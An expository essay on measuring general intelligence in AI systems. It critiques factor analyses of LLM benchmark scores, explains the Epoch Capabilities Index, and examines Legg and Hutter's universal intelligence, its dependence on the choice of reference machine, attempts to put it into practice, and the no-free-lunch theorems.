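Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024, when companies mostly took the same approach of training bigger models on more data. He argues that it then weakened as they began to specialise and to build models that reason at length before answering. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using the core benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond. The first four columns below contain his figures, and the last gives the largest possible second eigenvalue.

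| Period | Models | Share of first component | Second eigenvalue as printed | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.84 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.44 |

The eigenvalues for four benchmarks add up to 4, which sets the maximum. If the first component accounts for 79% of the variance, its eigenvalue is 3.16, which leaves 0.84 for all the others together. The printed values for the earliest and latest periods are therefore impossible.

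The error seems to be in the scaling. An appendix to the paper gives the second eigenvalues for the two middle periods as 0.24 and 0.42, and the printed values are larger by a factor of roughly n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models. Undoing this scaling for the other two periods gives about 0.83 and 1.41, which are both possible. Krakauer treats a second eigenvalue above 1 as a sign of a second factor, so after the correction the earliest period no longer shows that sign, but the latest still does.

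The small number of models is a bigger problem. With only three or four models, correlations between benchmark scores are often large by chance. If the scores were random and the benchmarks unrelated, the first component would still account for roughly 70% of the variance on average with three models, and roughly 60% with four. Krakauer's 79% and 64% are close to these figures. The fall to 64% is therefore very weak evidence, and arguably no evidence, that the general factor has declined in the latest models.

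In an appendix, Krakauer uses permutation tests to check whether the components could be due to chance. He shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which removes any relationship between benchmarks, and kept a component only if its eigenvalue was larger than in 95% of the shuffled tables. The first component passed in all seven analyses and the second in none. He did not run the test on the latest period because it has too few models, and he describes the second factor there as only suggestive.

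The remaining change is between the two middle periods, when the figure fell from 92% to 80% on four benchmarks and from 92% to 77% on five. Krakauer attributes this to real changes in how companies built models. But his tests show only that each period has a general factor, not that the factor was weaker in the later period, and each five-benchmark analysis covers just seven models. Average performance also rose from 59% to 80%. As scores approach the top of a benchmark, they bunch together, so small random differences matter more and correlations fall, even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

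Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between the five core benchmarks were then negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models gain in one area at the expense of another, for example in knowledge at the expense of code.

Subtracting the first component would by itself produce this result. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight in that component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. For five benchmarks with equal variance, this makes the average correlation −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found. The differences between pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59 and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests one cluster for difficult reasoning and another for routine procedures.

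He also found that the first component turned by 6.4 degrees once the sample included DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model. He takes this as a change in what it means for a model to be generally intelligent. But two directions 6.4 degrees apart are nearly identical, and leaving DeepSeek V3 out of the full sample turns the component by 5.6 degrees.

### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Besides age, a model's size is the most obvious thing that could raise all its scores. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts during training, correlated with the general factor at 0.54. The gains were steepest below about 10 billion parameters. But a bigger model has room for more separate skills, which would raise its scores even if they were unrelated. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that size causes a general ability, in the way that some psychologists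 look for a property of the brain that explains g.

Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If those collections contain plenty of algebra and law, a model that learns more of that text will improve at both, without using the same ability for each. This resembles Thomson's model of many independent elements. Some models have even more in common, because developers often make a new model by adjusting an existing one. Ilić and Gignac removed models whose names and parameter counts were too similar, but this could miss two descendants of one model that have different names.

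Developers can see most benchmarks before they build a model, and they want it to do well on all of them. Krakauer points out that ordinary psychological testing has no comparable feedback. If one school drilled its pupils for every test in a battery and another drilled them for none, the pooled scores would show a positive manifold, meaning that pupils who did well on one test would tend to do well on the others. The general factor would then partly measure which school a pupil attended. A company with more money and staff can similarly prepare its models for every benchmark.

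These studies also use a narrow range of tests, mostly written questions or code. A model that misreads instructions or handles English poorly will lose marks on all of them, so some of the correlation between scores may reflect skill at taking written tests. A factor derived from these scores gives little indication of how well a system would handle images, long tasks on a computer, or physical repairs.

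Size and training may well produce some broadly useful ability, so none of these confounds shows that the general factor is an illusion. But as with people, the correlations alone are not enough to distinguish such an ability from many separate ones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the correlations between benchmarks to give each model one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. An ordinary average would not work, because few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, and 60% on a hard benchmark indicates more ability than 60% on an easy one.

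The index solves this by using models that have taken several benchmarks to link the others. Suppose one model scores 80% on benchmark A and 40% on benchmark B, and a newer model scores 80% on B and 30% on C. B appears to be harder than A, and C harder still, so the newer model is probably the better one even if it never took A. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from a method that lets educational testers compare students who sat different exams:

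expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 points of ECI for WeirdML but only about 13 for ARC-AGI.

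Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, using only benchmark scores. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end do little to distinguish models. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains a recent change that improves the estimates of uncertainty around each score.

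The index predicts how a model should do on any of the component benchmarks, including those it hasn't taken. It also tracks at least one other measure of progress, the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses the method to forecast capabilities and detect sudden accelerations.

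Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and notes that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. It also warns that if developers optimise for particular benchmarks, as they can, the index will overestimate their models' capabilities.

The formula has only one capability number for each model, so it would produce a single ranking even if models had many unrelated abilities. The evidence for a general dimension is that the predicted scores closely match the actual ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests this further with a principal component analysis of the benchmark data. The first component gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for about half the variance.

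That is about the same as in people and much less than Krakauer's 90%, most likely because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied. They include video, computer use and a factory-building game as well as written questions. The figure is approximate because Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

The second component has only borderline statistical significance. It gives positive weights to tasks in which a model acts over many steps, such as office work on a computer, and negative weights to vision and very advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. The component appears to reflect a company's priorities, as Anthropic had concentrated on models that write code and carry out long tasks.

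Epoch uses this to distinguish two explanations for the general dimension. In the "deep" explanation, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many unrelated abilities, which improve together because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since a company's work on code did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for it, although such data could also improve performance on other tasks.

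A better test would be a benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer had trained for. If models with a high ECI still did well on it, that would support the deep explanation. Epoch admits that such a test is hard to arrange, because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

Recent results show a similar division between mathematics and code. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Epoch also calculates the index for individual fields. Astra scores 170 for mathematics, but in software engineering, one of the main uses of AI, it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167.

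Newer versions of both models have since taken the top two places. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. This is consistent with the ranking, because an index that compares models with each other doesn't show whether the top one is good enough for a particular job.

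### Puzzles and user preferences

Dhar and colleagues argue that benchmarks of intelligence don't predict what people want from a model. They compared scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of abstract visual puzzles, with rankings from LMArena, a website where users see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Models that scored higher on the puzzles did not always rank higher with users. The researchers also found that high puzzle scores did not reliably predict good performance on everyday tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text.

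The comparison is hard to weigh because the argument relies on charts, and the paper's text gives neither the number of models nor a correlation coefficient. Some disagreement between rankings is compatible with a strong general factor. Users may also vote for an answer because it is friendly or well laid out. If most models score close to zero on a difficult set of puzzles, their order will depend largely on luck.

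Still, the finding reveals a gap in the evidence for one dimension. The ECI includes ARC-AGI but leaves out rankings based on votes, because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Its good fit therefore can't show whether the qualities users prefer lie on the same dimension as benchmark success.

People would be even harder to place on that dimension. Most adults can solve many of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but would do little better than guess on PhD-level science questions, whereas for several years language models did much better on the science questions. In a sample that included both people and models, scores on the two benchmarks could correlate negatively, although they correlate positively among the models alone.

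## Universal intelligence and its dependence on a reference machine

A general factor depends on which people or models took the tests. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence avoids this problem because it scores each agent without comparing it to any other. But it gives more weight to simpler environments, and an environment's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it. Changing the language can therefore reverse the ranking of two agents.

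### Building the formula

The formula starts with V(π, μ), the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. The agent can be any rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment is a similar rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.

If the interaction never ends, the total reward could be infinite. Researchers usually prevent this by discounting, which shrinks each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten steps away counts as about 0.42, and an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter reject discounting because somebody would have to choose the factor, and for any planning horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. They instead include only environments whose total reward can never exceed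 1.

One of their examples is an environment that gives a reward of 2^(−k) in round k if the agent's last two actions were different, and nothing if they were the same. An agent that alternates between two actions collects all the available reward. An agent that acts at random collects half on average, and one that always repeats the same action gets nothing.

The measure covers every computable environment that meets this condition. An environment can involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. Legg and Hutter consider this the largest reasonable set and point out that there is no evidence the physical universe falls outside it.

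Each environment μ is then weighted according to its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of μ on a chosen reference machine. The reference machine is a universal computer, which can run any program translated into its language, so choosing the machine amounts to choosing a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has high complexity, because short programs are too few to produce more than a tiny fraction of such strings.

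An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit halves it. An environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Universal intelligence is the sum of the weighted values over all the environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The weights add up to at most 1. On the machines that Legg and Hutter use, no program is the beginning of another, so a string of bits chosen by coin flips can start with at most one program. The chance that it starts with a particular program of length n is 2^(−n), and because at most one can occur, these chances can't total more than 1. An agent's universal intelligence therefore lies between 0 and 1.

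### Why simple environments count more

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone taking an intelligence test might have to give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. A test that counts 10 as correct rewards people for preferring the simpler rule.

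The simpler rule can still be wrong. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player keeps the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. Any intelligent player will be saying yes every time by the 13th note, but on that note the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards the sensible choice on average, even though it sometimes leads to disaster.

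The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment with an elaborate structure could give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, which would make it complex but very easy.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, objects that Occam's razor applies to answers, whereas the programs in this measure are more like questions. A shorter answer may be better, but a longer program generally poses a harder question, and one would expect harder questions to earn more credit. He accepts that with infinitely many environments the weights must eventually shrink towards zero. One can also defend the weights as estimates of how likely an agent is to meet each environment, but that requires a reason to think that short programs on the chosen machine describe likely environments.

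### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check the formula on a series of simple agents. An agent that acts at random gets a low score because it can't exploit any pattern. A better agent keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually takes that action. It can't learn to alternate between actions, because its table doesn't include its last action. An agent that also records its recent actions can learn to alternate. An agent that plans two steps ahead can also give up a small reward now for a larger one in the next round. Each agent should generally score higher than the one before. Deep Blue should score below the agent with the simple table, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue would fail in very easy environments.

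AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, achieves the highest possible score. It starts by treating 2^(−K(μ)) as the probability that it is in environment μ. After each observation, it updates these probabilities and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI because no program can calculate K. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for a given output requires knowing which shorter programs eventually stop, and no general method can determine this.

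AIXI's top score is a consequence of the definitions. Universal intelligence is the reward an agent can expect if the environment is drawn using the weights, and AIXI maximises exactly that. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about a general version of the measure: *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the policies with the highest score are the ones that are optimal for an agent that uses the weights as its initial beliefs. (A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions.)

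A top score also doesn't mean that AIXI would be the best at any particular task. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving. Google's self-driving system started with a good deal of knowledge about roads, which AIXI would have to learn while driving.

### Two machines, two rankings

In an invented example with only three environments, agent X does very well in the first and badly in the other two, while agent Y is mediocre in the first and very good in the others.

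| | X's reward | Y's reward | Length on machine 1 | Weight | Length on machine 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| Environment 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| Environment 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4 bits | 1/16 |

On machine 1, X scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and Y scores 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.1125, or about 0.588, so Y is more intelligent. On machine 2, X scores about 0.488 and Y about 0.419, so X is more intelligent. The agents and their rewards are the same on both machines. The ranking changes only because two of the shortest programs are one bit longer on machine 2.

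X scores 0.4 more than Y in the first environment and 0.7 less in each of the others, so it leads whenever the first weight is more than 1.75 times the other two combined. If one agent did better in all three environments, it would lead whatever the weights. The choice of reference machine matters when agents have different strengths, as a plumber and a language model do.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They still list objectivity among the measure's virtues, arguing that it doesn't depend on subjective criteria. Both claims can be true only if there is an objective reason to choose one machine over another.

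### How far a machine can move a score

Hibbard proved that the choice of machine has to be constrained in some way. For any environment μ and any ε > 0, however small, there is a machine on which every agent π satisfies

V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε

A single environment can determine almost the whole score. To prove this, he constructs a machine that treats the one-bit program "1" as a description of μ, which gives μ a weight of 1/2. The machine runs ordinary programs only if they are preceded by a long string of zeros, and programs with fewer zeros never finish. If the string is ten zeros long, all the other environments together have a weight of less than 0.001. The machine is still universal because it can run any program that has ten zeros added to the front.

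If μ is a version of chess, an agent that earns 0.9 at chess scores at least 0.45, while an agent that always loses at chess but learns everything else perfectly scores less than 0.001. Under this reference machine, Deep Blue could rank among the most intelligent agents.

Hutter himself later helped to prove stronger results. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, treat the choice of a machine as a choice of weights, in which every environment has some positive weight and the total is at most 1. They discount future rewards and use a slightly larger class of environments than the original measure. They prove the following for any ε > 0:

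- For any AIXI, there are weights under which it scores at most ε, while the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable policy, there are weights under which it scores within ε of the highest possible score.
- For any weights, there are other weights such that an AIXI that uses those instead scores within ε of the lowest possible score under the original ones.

The proof of the first result uses a trap. If AIXI's first action would be "left", one can define an environment in which going left leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. This environment gets a weight of 0.999, and all the original weights are multiplied by 0.001. Every environment still has a positive weight, so the new weights are allowed. AIXI goes left and scores at most 0.001, but an agent that goes right scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

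One can prove the second result with an environment that gives a reward of 1 as long as the agent follows a particular policy, such as doing nothing, and 0 forever once it deviates. If this environment has a large enough weight, doing nothing scores as almost the most intelligent policy.

The third result relies on what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. They prove that for any computable policy π, any original weights and any ε > 0, there are new weights under which π's next action is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed π so far and continuing to follow it has an expected value above ε under the original weights.

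They construct an environment that behaves like the original mixture of environments while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any deviation. They blend it with the original mixture in the ratio 1 to ε. If ε is 0.01, an AIXI with these weights begins about 99% confident that deviating would leave it with a reward of 0 forever. Nothing it observes while following π can change this, since both parts of the blend predict the same observations. Even if the original mixture would give the maximum reward of 1 after a deviation, deviating is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. Following π is worth more than 0.01, so AIXI keeps following it.

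The third result follows if π is a computable policy that scores close to the minimum. For a less extreme case, suppose an agent predicts a sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about π will also get only a third of the bits right, whereas someone flipping a coin would get half.

These results undermine the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent. AIXI scores highest only if the tester uses the same reference machine as AIXI. Legg and Hutter had also cited a proof that AIXI approaches optimal performance wherever a general agent can. But Leike and Hutter point out that the proof doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because no single policy can approach optimal performance in all of them.

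Another apparent merit of AIXI was Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, even one of doing nothing, is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all the computable environments. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, there must be a situation in which the two act differently. One can then define an environment that leads up to that situation and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as π would, and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

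Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the reference machine. They trace this dependence to a lack of exploration. AIXI relies heavily on its initial beliefs, which can stop it from ever taking the actions that would show they are wrong. The agent BayesExp explores more, and its average performance approaches the optimum on any reference machine. But it has to take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

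The theorems show how some reference machines could affect a score, but not how much the score would vary between machines that anyone would seriously propose. Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural. Defenders of the measure can accept all these results if they have a principled way to exclude such machines.

### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem is the standard reply to worries about the choice of machine. Any universal machine can simulate any other with the help of a translation program. If a translator of c bits lets machine B simulate machine A, then anything with a complexity of n bits on A has a complexity of at most n + c bits on B, and c is the same whatever is being described. If c is 100 bits, it hardly matters for a file with a complexity of a million bits.

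The constant matters much more in universal intelligence because it appears in an exponent. Adding c bits to a program's length divides the weight by 2^c. The theorem guarantees only that an agent's score on B is at least 2^(−c) times its score on A. If c is 10, an agent that scores 0.9 on A could score as little as 0.0009 on B, a gap almost as wide as the scale allows.

The theorem works better for pure prediction than for agents. A predictor based on Kolmogorov complexity makes a bounded number of mistakes on any sequence that a program could generate, and changing the machine raises that bound by only a constant. Over an endless sequence, a few hundred extra mistakes become negligible. But an agent's mistakes can affect everything that happens to it afterwards. In the environment that punishes AIXI for going left, AIXI loses all its future reward after one mistake.

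Alexander (2019) raises an objection in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that makes the constant even more important. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, since there are infinitely many environments but only finitely many programs of 100 bits or fewer. Yet he argues that the environments below this threshold almost completely determine an agent's score. Hibbard had already shown more generally that, on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. This is because the weights have a finite sum, so the total weight of the remaining environments shrinks towards zero as more environments are counted.

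The figure of 100 bits is illustrative, because it depends on the reference machine. One of the machines that Leike and Hutter construct has no programs below a chosen length. A finite set can also be enormous, and the environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits could be far more varied than any existing test. But the objection weakens the claim that the measure meaningfully covers all computable environments. It also means that the invariance theorem offers the least protection for the simple environments that largely determine the score, because a difference of 100 bits is negligible only for very complex ones.

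### The search for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for example by restricting its number of internal states and symbols. They expect that switching between two simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and they report that the order of their simple agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of reference machine. But those agents are an easier test than agents with different strengths, like X and Y, because each simple agent can do roughly what the previous one could and more.

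Markus Müller made a more ambitious attempt to find the most natural machine, based on how easily the machines can imitate one another. He considered the programs each machine needs to imitate each of the others, and gave shorter programs higher probabilities. He hoped that repeatedly moving from machine to machine with these probabilities would lead to a stable distribution, which would favour the machines that others can easily imitate. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable, but it failed because no stable distribution exists.

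One could instead require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short translators. This moves the problem to the choice of a standard machine, and it may not exclude much. According to Leike and Hutter's bounds, a machine with a dogmatic prior and an ε of 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. The translator in the other direction has to include the policy, but a policy of doing nothing takes very little space.

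Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe how the choice of programming language could affect a real test. A language like Lisp makes lists easy to describe, so environments built from lists would count more. A language like Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. They think a very simple reference machine would emphasise small mathematical and logical problems, like those in some IQ tests, while a complex one could resemble the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics.

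Hibbard favours a measure that resembles the real world, and he thinks a formal measure's usefulness depends on how its weights represent that world. He proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because people describe much of the physical world with numbers. He would also set upper and lower limits on program length. He rejects weighting all environments of a given size equally, because he proved that under certain conditions this would give every agent the same score.

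Building the real world into the measure is a sensible way to design a test, but it gives up Legg and Hutter's original aim. They based their measure on computation to make it independent of any culture or species. A designer who includes the real world has to decide which parts of it matter and how much, as do people who take the weights from the economy.

Legg and Veness also reply that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score highly on any reference machine if they can train on sample environments before the test. An AIXI that could train would presumably learn not to go left. Training might not help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, since it would have the same reason not to explore then as in the test. The score would also depend on how much training the tester allows.

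### Comparisons that avoid the weights

The most obvious way to rank agents without the weights does not work. It would call one agent more intelligent than another if the first does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter's result about Pareto optimality shows that no policy is ever better than another in this sense.

Alexander instead treats environments as voters. Each votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, and a voting rule decides the winner. Majority voting can produce a cycle. Suppose the first of three environments ranks the agents Z, X, Y from best to worst, the second X, Y, Z, and the third Y, Z, X. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. Arrow's impossibility theorem says that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, every rule that satisfies a few reasonable conditions lets one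 voter dictate the result.

With infinitely many voters, other rules are possible that use an ultrafilter, which is in effect a list of the sets of environments that can win an election. For any set, either it or the set of all the other environments is on the list. Any set that contains a winning set also wins, and so does the overlap between two winning sets. The overlap condition prevents circular rankings. If X beats Y throughout one winning set and Y beats Z throughout another, then X beats Z throughout the overlap, so X beats Z overall.

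These comparisons give a definite and consistent answer for every pair of agents, as long as neither the agents nor the environments involve chance. The size of a victory doesn't affect them, so getting 10,000 more reward in an environment counts the same as getting 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by a positive number doesn't really change the environment.

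However, this approach replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of an ultrafilter, and two ultrafilters can rank the same agents differently. Alexander welcomes this, since different ultrafilters might measure different kinds of intelligence. A more serious practical problem is that mathematicians have proved both that the ultrafilters he needs exist and that nobody can give an example of one. Under such an ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can decide the comparison, so if each environment has one vote, an agent's results in the first billion make no difference. Alexander criticizes universal intelligence for the opposite fault, that a finite set of environments decides nearly everything. Because every real test is finite, the ultrafilter comparison is also useless for testing.

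One of his theorems gives a further reason for caution. Suppose two agents form a team that copies one of them in some situations and the other in the rest, choosing which to copy the first time they would act differently. The team always has the same rank as one of its members, even if each member is strong where the other is weak. A measure of general ability should arguably give such a team credit for being good at more things.

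Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* avoids the weights by scoring an agent on the hardest level of environments it can pass. The agent tries to predict each digit in a sequence of zeros and ones produced by the environment. The environment receives the agent's past predictions and is designed to use them to make its next prediction wrong. An agent passes if it eventually stops making mistakes. In one version, level m contains all the environments that a machine with at most m internal states can produce, and the agent's score is the highest level at which it passes every environment. This scoring gives more credit for hard environments than for easy ones, and it gives the agent time to learn.

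This measure doesn't allow a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. An agent that fails a single environment at level 1 scores zero, even if it passes almost everything at level 50. The measure also uses only prediction tasks. Hibbard argues that prediction is the essence of intelligence, but someone who disagrees will see this restriction as another choice about which tasks count.

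### Attempts to run the measure

Legg and Veness turned universal intelligence into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoided calculating K by generating programs at random, one bit at a time. A program of n bits has probability 2^(−n), so shorter programs come up more often and the average reward needs no further weighting. Every program that produces an environment contributes to its weight, not just the shortest.

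Their reference machine is BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that produces random symbols. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They ran each environment twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score 0.

They tested the random agent; an agent that tracks only the average reward of each action; three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning method; and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. Most of the tests used 10,000 sampled programs. When the agents had 100,000 rounds in each environment, they ranked in the expected order, with the random agent last and MC-AIXI first. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learned more slowly, but the order of the others stayed the same.

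The order also stayed much the same when the researchers changed the number of symbols available to the programs or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation. This is encouraging, but these are small changes to one language. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried only one reference machine, though they take some hope from its having worked on the first try. Most of the agents were also variations on similar ideas and differed mainly in sophistication. A stronger test would compare agents with different strengths on several unrelated languages.

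Almost 40% of the usable programs in the sample had ten symbols or fewer, which gives some idea of how much simple environments dominate. Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than five symbols uninteresting, while many with 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them. However, a significant share had 20 symbols or more, so the score didn't depend only on trivial cases.

To make the measure practical, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, propose sampling games from a game description language. They replace K with the length of a game's description plus the logarithm of its running time, a quantity that a computer can estimate. The agent practises until it signals that it is ready, within a time limit, and only its results after that count. They say the language should be "suitably biased" towards games that are meaningful and easy to run.

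Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed an "anytime test" that should work for people, animals and machines of any speed. A tester should be able to stop it at any point and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. To make this possible, the test adapts to the level of whoever is taking it and gives more weight to complex environments than the original measure does. The environments must respond quickly, distinguish between agents, and be balanced so that an agent doesn't score well merely because rewards are easy to get. Hibbard objects that the test uses a finite number of environments and so can't distinguish between agents above some level of intelligence.

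In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues used this kind of approach to test people and a simple Q-learning program. According to Legg and Veness, the environments had only three, six or nine states, with random connections between them, and the reward moved through the states along a fixed random path. People did no better than the program.

Few would conclude that a program that fills in a table of rewards is as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. They also criticise the test for not drawing its environments from a universal machine, as the universal intelligence measure does. But Legg and Hutter had suggested that people might do no better than some learning programs on that measure too, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from human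 senses. If a designer chose environments in which people clearly beat the program, the ranking would look more plausible, but it would be poor evidence that people are more intelligent, because the designer would have assumed this in choosing the environments.

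## Whether any system can be good at everything

An agent can have a high universal intelligence score without doing well in every environment, because most environments carry very little weight in the score. Some critics argue that no system could be good at everything, and that the idea of general intelligence is therefore mistaken. They often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search in 1997. According to these theorems, all learning or search methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems.

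### The smallest case

Suppose there are two objects, each with a label of 0 or 1. A learner sees the first object's label and has to predict the second's. There are four ways to label the objects and four fixed rules for making the prediction.

| Labels | Copy the first label | Switch it | Always predict 0 | Always predict 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 0, 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
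| 1, 0 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 1, 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

If the four labelings are equally likely, every rule is right half the time, and so is a coin flip. But suppose the two objects usually have the same label, so that the labelings have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Copying is then right 80% of the time, switching 20%, and the other two rules 50%.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a slightly larger example. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty, using only the previous days' results. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three, one day right in another three, and none right in the last. This holds whether the rule ignores the past or looks for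 patterns in it.

The theorems apply only to cases the learner hasn't seen, because otherwise a learner could score well by memorising answers. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) includes a diagram in which a general-purpose classifier has the same area under its performance curve as every other classifier.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) applies the result to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. A researcher holds back some of the data, tests each method on it and picks the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation, which picks the one that does worst, works just as well when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems.

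The theorem for search concerns methods that look for the best value of a function by trying one point after another. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes. Finding it takes two tries on average, whatever order someone opens the boxes in. If the prize is never in the third box, opening the first two boxes first takes 1.5 tries on average, while starting with the third takes 2.5.

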